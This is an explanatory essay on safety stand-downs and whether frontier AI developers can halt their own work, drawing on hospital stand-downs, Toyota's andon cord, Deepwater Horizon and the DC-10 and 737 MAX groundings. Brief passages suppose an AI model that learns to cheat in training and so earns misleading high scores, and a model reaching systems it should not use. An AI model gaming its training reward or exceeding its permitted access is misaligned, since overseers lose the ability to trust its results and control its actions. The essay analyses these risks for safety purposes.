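# Safety stand-downs, and whether a frontier AI developer can carry one out

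## What a safety stand-down is

A safety stand-down is a planned, temporary halt to normal work that an organisation orders so that people can find and fix hazards. Armed forces, builders, hospitals and software companies use the practice, often under other names. A line stop halts a production line when a worker or a machine detects a fault. A grounding order bars aircraft of a given type or fleet from flying until they meet some condition. In a feature freeze, a software company builds no new features until a set date or condition, while the existing product keeps running.

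Stand-downs vary considerably in how long they last and how much work they interrupt. On a US Navy ship, one usually lasts a day, and the crew stop everything except emergency repairs. *National Safety Stand-Down To Prevent Falls in Construction*, from the US workplace regulator OSHA, describes a voluntary break in which employers talk with workers about falls or inspect equipment. Schubert, Norman and colleagues (2026) use the term in *Use of Safety Stand-Down Initiatives to Reduce Hospital Harm Events* for an "executive-authorized operational halt", which could displace other projects at their New Orleans hospital for weeks.

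A frontier developer, a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability, is a harder case. A few such companies are competing to release the best model, and one that stops has to assume the others will continue. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, notes that the pace of development can create pressure to put speed ahead of risk management. Can a company under that pressure stop its own work for safety, and does stopping help?

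In a safety stand-down, a single organisation halts its own work, which it can do alone, and intends to resume it later. People use the word "pause" loosely, but a stand-down differs from several related measures. A recall takes back a product that customers already have. (For some AI models a recall is impossible, because once a developer publishes a model's parameters for anyone to download, nobody can retrieve the copies.) A delayed release withholds a finished product while work continues, often on its successor. OpenAI held GPT-4 back for seven months of alignment testing, according to *OpenAI Paces the Frontier*, from the newsletter mtslive. A permanent cancellation has no restart, so nobody has to decide what would make the work safe to resume. An industry-wide moratorium binds every competitor at once, which removes much of the competitive disadvantage of stopping, but rivals must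 first agree to it and then find a way to check on one another.

### Five things to look for in any stop

The trigger is the event or measurement that is supposed to start the stand-down. At the New Orleans hospital, managers called stand-downs when the monthly count of infections or falls jumped above the usual range or climbed quickly. AI companies that have triggers write them into a safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities require which safeguards and what the developer will do if the safeguards are missing. Twelve companies published or updated a framework in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If a trigger is loosely worded, people may argue about whether it has been met just when stopping is most expensive.

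Somebody must also have stop authority, the recognised power to order a halt. US rules for offshore oil and gas work (eCFR) give everyone on a facility the authority and responsibility to stop work that creates an imminent risk of death, serious injury or significant environmental harm, "without fear of reprisal". Whoever receives the instruction must comply at once. In the hospital, executives held this authority. The two arrangements suit different kinds of danger. A deckhand can see an unsafe lift and stop it in seconds, but getting a hospital's pharmacy and laboratory to drop their other projects for two months takes an executive's authority.

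The scope of a stop is which activities it covers and which it leaves running. Very few organisations can stop everything. The hospital kept treating patients throughout and postponed only work that could wait. The scope is worth checking closely, because a company can announce a halt in broad terms and apply it to a small part of its work.

Exit criteria are the conditions people must meet before halted work restarts. Offshore, anyone may stop the job, but only the person with ultimate authority over the facility may restart it, after determining that the danger has gone, and the decision must then be put in writing. The hospital relied more on a schedule, with a stand-down period of six to nine weeks, after which its ordinary quality groups took over any unfinished work. A date is easier to keep than a condition, but reaching it doesn't show that anyone has removed the hazard. Outsiders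 can seldom judge either kind of criterion from a press statement, but an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a lab with access close to an employee's, has a better chance of doing so.

The last question is who bears the burden of a stand-down. It may fall on workers who lose hours, customers who wait, or shareholders. Pretraining a large AI model, the long first stage of its training, occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and the chips cost money even when idle. Rivals also keep working during the stop. Whoever bears the burden will usually be the first to press for the stand-down to end, which directly affects whether the exit criteria hold.

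### Whether the stop happened, and whether it helped

A stop is executable if work can actually cease and stay halted until the exit criteria are met. It is effective if people remove hazards and later harm falls. A stop can be executable without being effective, and Schubert and colleagues report an unusually clear example.

In 2022 their hospital held a stand-down over bloodstream infections that start at central lines, the catheters that run into large veins. Six groups of staff took part, every group completed at least one action, and the final report came out nine weeks after the announcement. The stand-down went to plan, but the hospital counted 47 of these infections in the twelve months before it and 46 in the twelve months before the next such stand-down, in 2023. Schubert and colleagues conclude that the first had "little or no impact". Staff thought that its actions had been too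 narrow to change how people worked. The second stand-down involved nine groups, including the pharmacy, the laboratory and the cleaners, and took eleven weeks instead of the planned eight to ten. In the six months that followed, the hospital counted five infections, or fewer than one a month, compared with nearly four a month before.

Even a drop in incidents may not mean that fewer people are hurt. After another of the hospital's stand-downs, the monthly rate of inpatient falls dropped by about a fifth, from 371 falls in twelve months to 221 in nine, but falls that injured the patient did not decrease.

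The yearly stand-down against falls in American construction presents the same puzzle on a national scale. It can clearly be carried out, since OSHA scheduled the thirteenth for May 2026 and an earlier one reached more than a million workers. *National Campaign to Prevent Falls in Construction* (2017), a public-health notice, reports that falls accounted for 350 of 937 construction deaths in 2015 (37%). OSHA gives 320 of 1,008 for 2018 (32%) and 389 of 1,034 for 2024 (38%). These figures show no lasting improvement, but they don't measure how many workers would have died without the campaign.

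The effectiveness of stand-downs is hard to show mainly because that comparison is missing, and their timing makes it harder. Organisations stop after a bad run. The hospital, for example, called its second infection stand-down after two months with unusually many cases. Any bad run is partly bad luck, which tends not to repeat, so the following months would probably look better even without a stand-down (an effect called regression to the mean).

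British speed cameras show how large regression to the mean can be. The authorities chose camera sites partly because those stretches of road had recently had many collisions. Allsop (2010), in *The Effectiveness of Speed Cameras*, reviews an estimate for 164 urban sites with mobile cameras. Fatal and serious collisions were 51.6% lower than expected after allowing for the general trend alone, but 17.6% lower after also allowing for regression to the mean. Suppose the trend alone pointed to 100 such collisions, and about 48 took place. Regression to the mean would have reduced the number to about 59 without any cameras, so it accounts for about 41 of the avoided collisions and the cameras for about ten.

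Records from four areas show the bad patch. Serious collisions or casualties at sites that later got cameras rose from 757 in one three-year period to 910 in the next, while such figures were falling nationally by about 3.5% a year. Evaluators later used the second period as the baseline for judging the cameras.

Correcting for all this takes judgement. The standard method replaces a site's own recent record with a weighted average of that record and the typical figure for similar sites, so the result depends on which sites count as similar. Allsop quotes one analyst's complaint: "Give me an appropriate mean, and I will gladly allow for regression to it!" Allsop suspects that the correction went too far here, because the comparison roads were ordinary ones, while engineers and police had picked the camera sites for a history of speed-related collisions. The true reduction may well have been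 more than 17.6%. A real effect can remain after careful correction. Graham, Naik and colleagues (2019), in *Do speed cameras reduce road traffic collisions?*, found earlier estimates ranging from no reduction to 55%, and used a method designed to compare like with like to estimate a 15% reduction in England.

Serious incidents at AI companies are so rare that there is barely an average rate for them to return to after a bad period. There are even fewer frontier developers, and none is a clean comparison for another, partly because they influence each other. The review *Red light camera interventions for reducing traffic violations and traffic crashes* describes much the same problem as spillover, in which a camera at one junction also changes how people drive at junctions without one. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives an example among AI labs, where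 a disclosure by OpenAI prompted Anthropic to carry out its own investigation. With so few incidents to count, a record of particular hazards that staff found and removed during a stop is probably better evidence that the stop worked than a quiet few months afterwards.

Quiet months may not last in any case. At the hospital, part of the improvement in infections and falls had gone after six months. The Naval Safety Center's *The Half-Life of "Scared"*, which takes its title from a US Navy phrase for this fading, tries to estimate how long it takes. From fifteen years of mishaps, its analysts modelled an average of 193 days before a similar mishap recurred, with only 0.4% of recurrences in the first 90 days. They concluded that crews stay vigilant for about three months and have forgotten the lesson after six. The 193-day average would show little on its own, since any recurring event has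 some average gap. The 0.4% is more striking, because if mishaps came purely at random at that average rate, more than a third of the gaps would be shorter than 90 days. But a bell curve with the model's stated spread also gives 0.4%, and gaps between accidents rarely follow a bell curve, so the precision is doubtful even if the fading is real.

### What an AI lab can halt

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists, in order, the stages a model goes through. In pretraining, the first and usually the longest stage of training, the model learns from a very large body of data. Later, in reinforcement learning (RL), the model tries tasks and receives a reward for success. Developers use RL to improve skills such as mathematics and programming. Engineers then build the model into a product. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a product that combines several models with a chat window, web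 access and other features. Staff may use a model inside the company, for example to write code, and the company may release it to customers.

These activities use different people and machines, and a lab can halt one while the others continue, so "pause" has at least five meanings.

| What the lab halts | What can carry on | Hazard that remains |
|---|---|---|
| New product features | All training, and existing products | Models keep growing more capable |
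| Pretraining | RL on models that already exist | Those models can still gain new skills |
| Reinforcement learning | Pretraining, and use of existing models | Existing models keep acting for staff and customers |
| Internal use of a model | Work on products that run on other models | The public still uses whatever the lab has released |
| Release | Everything inside the lab | Unreleased models still act on the lab's own systems |

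In practice, the rows overlap. During RL a model may run programs and use tools, so an order against running it with tools will also stop some training. The right row depends on the hazard. A feature freeze can free hundreds of engineers to repair a company's security, but it doesn't directly address a model that has learned to cheat in training. A delayed release protects customers but not the company itself, which may already be using the model.

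The labs often prefer the word "pacing", meaning slowing the growth of capabilities so that safeguards can keep up, without stopping altogether. Anthropic distinguishes pacing within a company, a series of decisions to put safety before speed when the two conflict, from pacing across the field, which needs governments and rival companies to coordinate. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued that the point is for labs to give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, however long that takes, rather than wait out a fixed delay, which makes those standards the exit criteria for pacing. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), which reported her remark, said there was no assurance that the labs would take that time and that market pressure would be one of the factors determining whether they did.

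In 2026 two frontier developers halted some of this work. Anthropic stopped most new product features and later its riskier RL. OpenAI suspended RL for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Neither company stopped everything, and eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* called OpenAI's pause "narrower than the word implies".

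## Factory line stops, from Toyota in the 1950s to Deepwater Horizon

A line stop is the smallest kind of stand-down. One worker can start it, and it often ends within a minute. Toyota traces the idea to a power loom of 1896 that stopped by itself when a thread broke. A loom without such a device keeps weaving faulty cloth until somebody notices, so somebody has to watch it. Toyota calls the principle jidoka, or "automation with a human touch", and applies it to workers as well as machines.

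American car plants, by contrast, kept the line moving when workers found a defect. *The Machine That Changed the World* (Womack, Jones and Roos, 1990), based on a five-year Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) study of the industry, explains that head offices graded plant managers on how many cars they built against the schedule and on quality as measured after repairs. A repair crew could fix a misaligned part at the end of the line, but the plant could make up lost minutes only with expensive overtime.

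Taiichi Ohno, the engineer who reorganised Toyota's production after the Second World War, hung a cord above every workstation and told workers to pull it to stop the line when they found a problem. At first the line stopped constantly and the workers became discouraged, but errors fell as they learned to trace faults to their causes. Workers had much less to fear from exposing a problem because Toyota had guaranteed them jobs for life, an advantage that later imitators lacked. Toyota gave the guarantee in settling a labour dispute, in which it also dismissed a quarter of its workforce and its president resigned to take responsibility.

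### From the cord to the cause

Suppose a worker finds a bolt that won't tighten. The worker pulls a cord, and a lamp with the station's number lights up on a large board called an andon (the Japanese word for a lantern). The car keeps moving. A team leader hurries over, and if the two fix the bolt within the work cycle, which lasts roughly a minute, the leader pulls the cord again and the line doesn't stop.

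If the problem isn't fixed in time, the line halts at what Toyota calls the fixed position, where each worker has completed one whole job. A 1992 Toyota booklet, quoted in Lean Blog's *What Toyota’s 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026), explains that the delay gives the supervisor time to solve the problem and keeps the workstations in step when the line does stop. Even then, most of the plant may keep running, because small stocks of part-built cars between sections allow one section to pause without cutting off the next one's supply.

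The andon system depends on someone responding to the signal. When a colleague asked Ohno how to write standard instructions for support staff, who can't know where the next problem will be, Ohno replied, "Once the andon flashes, start moving; go fix the problem." Lean Blog's *Where Was Toyota’s First Andon Cord?* (2026), which retells the exchange, adds that many organisations install the signal but have nobody available to answer it.

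Once the immediate fault has been dealt with, Toyota looks for its cause by asking "why?" about five times. Ohno's *Toyota Production System* (1978) gives the example of a machine that has stopped. A fuse blew because a dry bearing had overloaded the machine. The bearing was dry because the oil pump was weak, the pump was weak because its shaft had worn, and the shaft had worn because the pump had no filter to keep out metal scrap. Someone who stopped at the first answer would replace the fuse, and the machine would fail again.

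Toyota exported the system to California in 1984, when it opened New United Motor Manufacturing (NUMMI), a joint venture with General Motors (GM). Some of the GM staff doubted that workers should have the right to stop the line. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *How to Change a Culture*, John Shook, whom Toyota had hired to help train NUMMI's employees, recalls Toyota answering that workers would have an obligation to stop the line whenever they found a problem. Making it an obligation changes what a worker may have to justify, from stopping the line to letting a known fault pass.

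In *The ‘Learning Bureaucracy’* (Adler, 1992), NUMMI's head of manufacturing says that workers pulled the cord about 100 times a day on the final assembly line, and that the line stood still for about 30 minutes per shift. That is about 6% of an eight-hour shift, but with two shifts a day it averages only 36 seconds per pull, and many pulls didn't stop the line at all.

Shook's trainees came back from Japan most impressed by the absence of blame. They said Toyota asked "five whys" where GM had asked "five whos". But trainers did call people out "loud and clear" for repeating the same mistake.

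### What a two-minute stop costs

According to Lean Blog's *What Is an Andon Cord?* (2012), a guide at a Toyota plant told visitors that managers might have to choose between losing $1 million now by stopping the line and losing $10 million later by letting it run. The guide didn't say where the figures came from. A smaller example, with illustrative numbers, shows what the choice depends on.

On a hypothetical line that builds one car a minute, a worker notices a loose connector in the wiring behind the dashboard. Fixing it stops a section of 300 people for two minutes. They make up the time after the shift at $90 an hour each, or $1.50 a minute, so the stop costs 300 × 2 × $1.50 = $900. If the car continues to the end of the line instead, a mechanic paid $60 an hour spends three hours taking the dashboard apart, which costs $180. If the fault reaches a customer, the repair and a temporary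 replacement car cost $1,000.

| Where the plant deals with the fault | One faulty car | The same fault on 240 cars |
|---|---|---|
| At the station, with a two-minute stop | $900 | $900 |
| At the end of the line | $180 | $43,200 |
| After a customer finds it | $1,000 | $240,000 |

The American managers were right about a single car, since repairing it later costs a fifth as much as stopping the line. Stopping saves money when the fault would otherwise have repeated on more than five cars. If a car takes four hours to travel from this station to final inspection, another 240 cars will have passed the station by the time an inspector finds the first loose connector. Repairing that many cars costs as much as 48 stops, so the plant would break even if just one stop in 48 caught a fault of this kind.

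This is why the search for causes matters so much to the economics. A plant that stops, tightens the connector and starts again has paid $900 for a $180 repair. It also explains why Toyota could afford false alarms, which mostly ended before the line reached the fixed position. (The example leaves out injuries. A loose brake pipe could justify a stop on the first car.)

### The evidence from three car plants

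The MIT programme compared plants that had the cord with plants that didn't. MacDuffie and Pil, who later worked on the study, say it began in 1986, when John Krafcik, a student and former NUMMI engineer, compared four factories. Womack and colleagues published the figures for three of them. The hours are adjusted for differences in car size, optional equipment and the tasks each plant did itself, and the defects are those buyers reported.

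| | GM Framingham, 1986 | Toyota Takaoka, 1986 | NUMMI, 1987 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly hours per car | 31 | 16 | 19 |
| Assembly defects per 100 cars | 130 to 135 | 45 | 45 |
| Typical stock of parts | 2 weeks | 2 hours | 2 days |

At Framingham, in Massachusetts, only senior managers could stop the line for any reason other than safety, but it often stopped because machines broke down or parts ran out. At Takaoka, any worker could stop the line, and Womack and colleagues saw that it almost never stopped, because the plant had already removed most of the causes of stoppages.

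Comparing Framingham with Takaoka, however, overstates the gap between American and Japanese plants. When the researchers extended their survey, they found that Framingham was the worst American-owned plant in North America. By late 1989, the average plant of the three big American carmakers needed 48% more effort than the average Japanese plant and had 50% more defects, a much smaller gap than between Framingham and Takaoka.

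NUMMI is a better test because it took over a GM factory in Fremont that had closed in 1982, and about 85% of the hourly workers it first hired had worked there before. According to Krafcik's figures, which Adler reproduces, the old plant used 43.1 hours per car in 1978, compared with 20.8 at NUMMI, before any adjustment. With adjustments the fall was smaller, from about 29 hours to 19.6.

Much had changed besides the cord. NUMMI was building a car that Toyota had designed to be easy to assemble and had already been making in Japan. Applicants went through three days of tests, and many had been out of work for two years. The new contract promised no layoffs except in a severe crisis, and it replaced more than 80 job categories for production workers with one. People also worked harder. Engineers at the old plant had set jobs to fill about 45 seconds of every minute, while NUMMI aimed for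 57. Labor Notes (2010), a publication for union activists, attacked the whole system for teaching managers to split jobs into more repetitive and less skilled pieces.

Nobody knows how much of the improvement came from the cord. In *High Performance Manufacturing* (1988), Krafcik and Roos studied 54 assembly plants in 15 countries and found that production management policy was the strongest predictor of performance. But the right to stop the line is only one of the practices that make up such a policy. Joel Smith, the car workers' union representative responsible for NUMMI, told Adler that a company that copied one part without "the whole package" would probably see little effect.

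Even at NUMMI, the cord system was vulnerable to pressure from management. The head of manufacturing measured progress on quality partly by the fall in the number of pulls. This was risky because pulls fall when workers become afraid as well as when faults become rarer. Bob Silva, a team leader from a dissident group in the union, told Adler that supervisors had begun running over to restart the line, sometimes without asking why it had stopped. Silva suspected that management was tracking who caused the downtime. Adler's later interviews suggested that the problem had passed.

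### The same cord at Van Nuys

In 1987 GM brought the system to its plant at Van Nuys, near Los Angeles. The Los Angeles Times' *State’s Two Car Plants* (1990) reports that the plant got the electric boards, the chimes that sounded when a worker had a problem, and at least a week of classes about teamwork, and that workers had formal power to stop the line and fix a fault.

A few months after the start, the plant manager sent workers a letter chastising them for stopping the line so often. Workers told the newspaper that managers discouraged stops and were "too busy keeping the line moving" to train people in one another's jobs. At one of the new team meetings, a foreman listed the ways workers could be fired. One night the plant ran out of a reinforcing panel for one side of the car, and a supervisor spent 20 minutes trying to hammer a panel for the other side into place.

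A leaked GM audit found that in one month of 1989 only about 35% of the cars at Van Nuys passed final inspection without repairs. At NUMMI, 85% passed over 13 months. Here too the cord was only one of several differences between the plants. NUMMI had 220 robots and Van Nuys had 24, and Van Nuys was building a sports car with old design problems.

The threat to jobs may have done more damage than the letter. While GM was introducing the NUMMI approach, it made Van Nuys compete with a plant in Ohio and said it would close the loser, according to *Faster, Better, Cheaper in the History of Manufacturing*. Any downtime a worker caused might then count against the whole plant. Toyota's job guarantee had removed that fear before Ohno's workers began stopping the line.

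The equipment can also make stopping impractical. Near Detroit in 1995, Shook watched a worker fit the wrong part, notice the mistake, and see the car move out of reach. The nearest stop button was about 30 paces away and would have shut down the entire line. The worker did nothing, and nobody else found out. Lean Blog's *Thirty Years Later, “Keep the Line Running” Is Still the Message* (2026) quotes an assembler in Louisville who wrote in an online review of their employer, "The line doesn't stop." People who post such reviews are hardly a fair sample, but Van Nuys workers made the same complaint.

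### Deepwater Horizon

On the evening of 20 April 2010, gas from an oil well in the Gulf of Mexico exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig that BP was leasing from Transocean. Eleven of the 126 people aboard died. Both companies' policies gave everyone on the rig the authority to stop unsafe work.

Before leaving the well, the crew had to check that the cement at the bottom was holding back the oil and gas. They lowered the pressure in the well and watched whether it stayed down. According to *Deep Water*, the report of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill (2011), the pressure in the drill pipe came back up each time the crew released it and finally stood at 1,400 pounds per square inch, a sign that the well was leaking. Somebody offered a harmless explanation, but every industry expert the commission later consulted rejected it. The crew repeated the test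 on a second, smaller pipe, saw no flow for half an hour, and decided that the well had passed, although the drill pipe was still under pressure.

At about eight o'clock the crew began to pump out the heavy drilling mud that was holding the oil and gas down. The pressure later rose when it should have fallen. When the crew turned off the pumps to investigate, at around half past nine, oil and gas were already in the well. The first explosion came about 20 minutes later. A separate federal investigation, by the offshore regulator and the Coast Guard, concluded that the crew's failure to stop work after several warnings contributed to the blowout.

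Fear may have played a part. A survey of the rig a few weeks earlier found that 46% of the crew thought some colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. Pressure to save time and money may have too, since the well was about six weeks late and $58 million over budget. The commission found that many of the companies' riskier decisions saved time and money, intentionally or not.

But the people who ran the test carried on because they had persuaded themselves that the well was safe, not because they were afraid to stop. They included the senior drillers and BP's own supervisors on the rig, who had the authority to stop and needed no special courage to use it. They had already spent hours discussing the readings. Neither company had a written procedure for interpreting the test, and BP had no effective rule that the crew must call engineers ashore when the data were confusing.

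The US offshore rules that protect anyone who stops a dangerous job date from 2013, three years after the Deepwater Horizon disaster. They would have been more help to a deckhand who was afraid to stop the job than to the people reading the gauges.

### Faults that nobody can see

Van Nuys and the Deepwater Horizon both suggest that formal authority to stop work does little unless people can use it safely and get help quickly. The drilling crew's mistake suggests that someone must also recognise the fault in time to act.

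Van Nuys had a small version of this problem. Chris Mathis fitted brake pipes there with a powered wrench that often slipped and dented the metal, and he couldn't tell by looking whether a pipe was damaged. No cord could have helped him, but the fault became obvious within minutes, when a worker at the next station added brake fluid and it leaked. Leaks were so common that the plant had a reservoir under the floor to catch the fluid, but GM failed to ask why they happened.

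Some faults at an AI company are as easy to spot as the loose bolt. An engineer who sees a model reach a system it shouldn't be using can stop it immediately, if the company makes that safe and easy. Other faults are easy to misread, like the pressure in the drill pipe. A model that has learned to cheat in training earns high scores, so anyone watching the scores would mistake the fault for success. A lab needs a test that exposes such faults, like the brake fluid, and it needs to decide in advance what to do if the result is unclear.

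Under Toyota's fixed-position system, once a worker has pulled the cord, the line stops unless somebody deals with the problem in time. On the Deepwater Horizon, work continued unless somebody stopped it, and a doubtful reading was not enough to make anyone do so. In 2026, OpenAI adopted a rule close to Toyota's, under which staff pause an activity if nobody clears an alert within 30 minutes.

The help is harder for an AI developer to copy. NUMMI's team leaders trained new workers and filled in for absent ones, so the person who answered the lamp usually knew the job and could often fix the fault in under a minute. When a model misbehaves, the fault may be new to everyone at the company, and finding its cause can take weeks. Stops that long can't happen 100 times a day, and each needs a much stronger reason than a worker's hunch about a bolt.

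## Aircraft groundings and military stand-downs, 1979 to 2025

A grounding is much rarer than a line stop and usually lasts weeks or months, while a military stand-down often ends after a day. A government regulator normally orders a grounding, and can do so over the manufacturer's objections. In the United States, that regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

### The DC-10 in 1979

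On 25 May 1979 an American Airlines DC-10 lost its left engine, along with the pylon that held it to the wing, while taking off from Chicago. The aircraft stayed in the air for 31 seconds, then rolled over and crashed, killing all 271 people on board and two on the ground. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1979), the damage disabled the stall warning and made some of the left wing's slats retract. Slats are movable panels that help a wing produce lift at low speed. The crew slowed the aircraft, the normal response to losing an engine, and the left wing stalled.

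The FAA took twelve days to ground the DC-10 indefinitely. Kraus (2023), in *Tensions, Trials, and Tribulations*, an official FAA history, describes three earlier, narrower orders. On 28 May the FAA told airlines to inspect certain pylon parts by midnight or park the aircraft. The next day it grounded the fleet until airlines had completed a fuller inspection, which they did quickly. On 4 June it ordered another check on aircraft whose engines and pylons had been removed for maintenance.

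Meanwhile, an association of airline passengers asked the courts for a complete grounding. One federal judge refused because the effect on travellers would be "absolutely tremendous". Another ordered one on 5 June but withdrew the order that evening.

Late that night FAA officials learned of more cracks, which seemed unrelated to the maintenance method that investigators suspected. The FAA's chief spokesman, Jerome Doolittle, said the cracks were appearing "for reasons we don't understand". Langhorne Bond, the head of the FAA, agreed by telephone from London to ground the fleet.

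In *British Caledonian Airways Limited v. Langhorne Bond*, a later ruling on the grounding, Judge Robb (1981) recounts that the FAA eventually blamed maintenance for those cracks too. The first round of inspections had missed the cracks, so the FAA still had good reason to distrust the inspections, and the later finding about maintenance doesn't make the grounding a mistake.

### How one order stopped every American DC-10

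An airliner needs a type certificate, which the manufacturer holds for the design, and an airworthiness certificate for the individual aircraft. Early on 6 June the FAA suspended the DC-10's type certificate. Robb explains that this also left every US-registered DC-10 without an effective airworthiness certificate. The FAA therefore didn't have to persuade each of the eight airlines, or find a fault in each of their 138 aircraft.

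The order required less evidence to ground the DC-10 than to return it to service. The FAA could ground the aircraft if it had reason to believe that it "may not" meet federal design standards, but the suspension would last until the head of the FAA found that it met them. On the Deepwater Horizon, by contrast, the crew carried on despite a doubtful reading.

An FAA official handed the order to the president of McDonnell Douglas, which made the DC-10, at 3:48 a.m. in Los Angeles. The company called it "extreme and unwarranted", according to Time's *Debacle of the DC-10*. It appealed to the NTSB, as the law required before it could go to court, and the aircraft stayed on the ground in the meantime. A judge opened the hearing on 2 July, but the board halted it the same day. The FAA lifted the suspension on 13 July, before anyone had ruled on the appeal. Managers can often overrule their own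 safety staff in an afternoon, but McDonnell Douglas could not restart DC-10 flights itself.

The order also removed an airline's main reason to keep flying the DC-10. If American had parked its DC-10s voluntarily, some of its passengers would have moved to other airlines that flew the same aircraft. American would have lost money, and those passengers would have been no safer. After 6 June, no US airline could win customers by flying DC-10s while a more cautious rival parked its own. The burden was still uneven, because airlines with many DC-10s lost more flights than those with few, and the order did not ground the competing wide-bodied jets made by Boeing and Lockheed.

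The FAA tried to extend the order to foreign airlines by banning their DC-10s from US airspace. Many foreign governments also grounded their own aircraft, and a total of about 274 DC-10s stopped flying, according to the trade publication The Air Current. But on 12 June the European authorities' joint conference called the continued grounding "irresponsible and frivolous". The authorities agreed on their own programme of inspections, and Britain restored its DC-10s' certificates on 19 June, more than three weeks before the United States did. Other European countries followed, and the FAA let their DC-10s fly over the United States but not land there.

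In 1981 Judge Robb and two other judges ruled that the ban on foreign aircraft had been unlawful. Under an international agreement, countries must accept one another's airworthiness certificates if the standards behind them are high enough. Airlines that all answered to one regulator had kept to the stop, but among airlines with different regulators it had broken down within two weeks.

### What had to change before the DC-10 flew again

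The FAA set up three investigations, and more than a thousand people took part in the largest. Investigators traced the damage to a shortcut. McDonnell Douglas told airlines to take the engine off the pylon before taking the pylon off the wing. American and Continental removed both together with a forklift, which saved hours of work. To put them back, the driver had to line up several tonnes of metal with the wing. Time gives the permitted error as one-sixteenth of an inch, and a slightly larger error could crack the pylon. McDonnell Douglas had advised against the method, but American classed it as a minor change, which an airline could make without FAA approval.

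The investigators also found hazards that had nothing to do with forklifts. Pylons on 31 aircraft had loose, failed or missing fasteners. McDonnell Douglas's original safety analysis did not cover what would happen to the rear of the pylon if a particular link broke, and the company hadn't updated the analysis when it fitted heavier engines. A grounding that covered only the aircraft of the two airlines that used forklifts would have missed these problems.

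The FAA's exit criteria, which the NTSB reproduces, combined immediate repairs with inspections that would continue for as long as the aircraft flew.

| When | What the airline had to do |
|---|---|
| Before the next flight | Inspect the pylons and slats, correct every defect and improve the stall warning |
| Every 100 flying hours | Check the bearing at the rear of the pylon and the link that carries the engine's thrust |
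| Every 600 flying hours | Look for cracks in the rear of the pylon and its attachment to the wing, partly with ultrasound |
| Every 1,500 and 3,000 flying hours | Carry out further inspections of the pylon |
| After a hard landing or severe turbulence | Inspect the pylon before flying again |

The FAA addressed the use of the forklift in a separate clause. From then on, an aircraft would be legally unfit to fly if mechanics had installed its engine and pylon as one piece, a practice the manufacturer had only advised against.

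The inspections were fairly quick. *DC 10 ban may be lifted today*, in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, put them at 150 hours of work per aircraft, which ten mechanics could complete in two long days. Most of the 37 days on the ground were spent finding out what to inspect, so a fixed one-week stand-down would have ended before anyone knew.

The FAA let the DC-10 fly again before every improvement had been made. Its investigations produced 84 recommendations, and almost two months after the aircraft's return it had completed 32% of them. A requirement to give the co-pilot a separate stall-warning device came in January 1980. To lift the grounding, the FAA had to judge which hazards could soon bring down another aircraft and which could wait. Bond called the grounding "the second hardest decision I ever made" and said that the hardest was to lift it.

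The grounding burdened airlines, their passengers and the manufacturer, regardless of their share of the blame. The fines were more selective but small. American paid $500,000 and Continental $100,000 for using the forklift method, and McDonnell Douglas paid $300,000 for quality control failures.

In early 1980, after a further review with more than 5,000 pages of calculations, the FAA said the DC-10's pylons would be safe for the aircraft's 25-year life if airlines maintained them properly. In 2025, an engine and pylon separated from an MD-11, a later aircraft with a similar pylon, and it crashed. The FAA grounded the MD-11 and then extended the order to the DC-10, according to AVweb's *FAA Expands MD-11 Grounding to DC-10 and MD-10*. The cause was still under investigation at that point. Any DC-10 that had been through the 1979 grounding was by then at least 46 years old, so the 2025 crash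 is weak evidence about whether the earlier repairs worked. The FAA used much the same exit criterion as in 1979. No aircraft could fly until its operator had inspected it and corrected any faults by an approved method.

### Why the 737 MAX kept flying

The Boeing 737 MAX crashed twice before the FAA grounded it. On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air MAX fell into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157.

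The fullest account of the months in between is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, and its tone is often prosecutorial, but it draws on internal documents and interviews with the people involved. Much of it concerns the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilot. A false reading from a single sensor could trigger MCAS repeatedly, and Boeing had left the system out of the pilots' manual.

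After the first crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive to airlines but let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a new version of MCAS. On 27 November 2018 Boeing officials met the American Airlines pilots' union. One official said the fix might take "six weeks-ish". An official also acknowledged that another crash would be even worse than the first. The second crash happened 15 weeks later, and the MAX was still grounded when the committee published its report in September 2020.

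The six-week estimate was an argument for grounding the aircraft, though it can make the decision to keep flying look reasonable because the risk would apparently be brief. If Boeing had been right, a grounding in late November would have ended in January with the software repaired. The repair took longer, so a grounding that lasted until it was ready would still have been in force in March. In either case, the Ethiopian aircraft wouldn't have taken off with the old software.

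Boeing also had evidence that pilots might not save an aircraft from an MCAS failure. FAA guidance allowed four seconds for a pilot to recognise and react to this type of problem. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and found the result "catastrophic". At least six internal Boeing documents mentioned the test, but the company told the committee it could find no record of sharing it with the FAA.

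On 17 December 2018 Boeing gave the FAA a presentation on how it had developed MCAS, and acknowledged several gaps. Its engineers had identified the danger of a false sensor reading but hadn't analysed it in their assessment of possible failures, and they hadn't repeated that assessment after changing MCAS during flight tests. Boeing nevertheless concluded that it had broken no rules, and the FAA reached the same conclusion early in 2019. Committee staff later asked Ali Bahrami, the FAA's top safety official, whether such discoveries after the first crash had raised serious concerns. He said they had not, because the design relied on pilots to intervene.

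The FAA still had the legal power it had used against the DC-10, which Congress had carried over into the U.S. Code (2009), but it applied a different test. In 1979 it stopped an aircraft because the aircraft might not meet the standards. In early 2019 it asked whether Boeing had violated the standards, found that it hadn't, and left the aircraft in service. The committee concluded from the same finding that the rules themselves were inadequate, because an aircraft could comply with all of them and still crash twice in five months.

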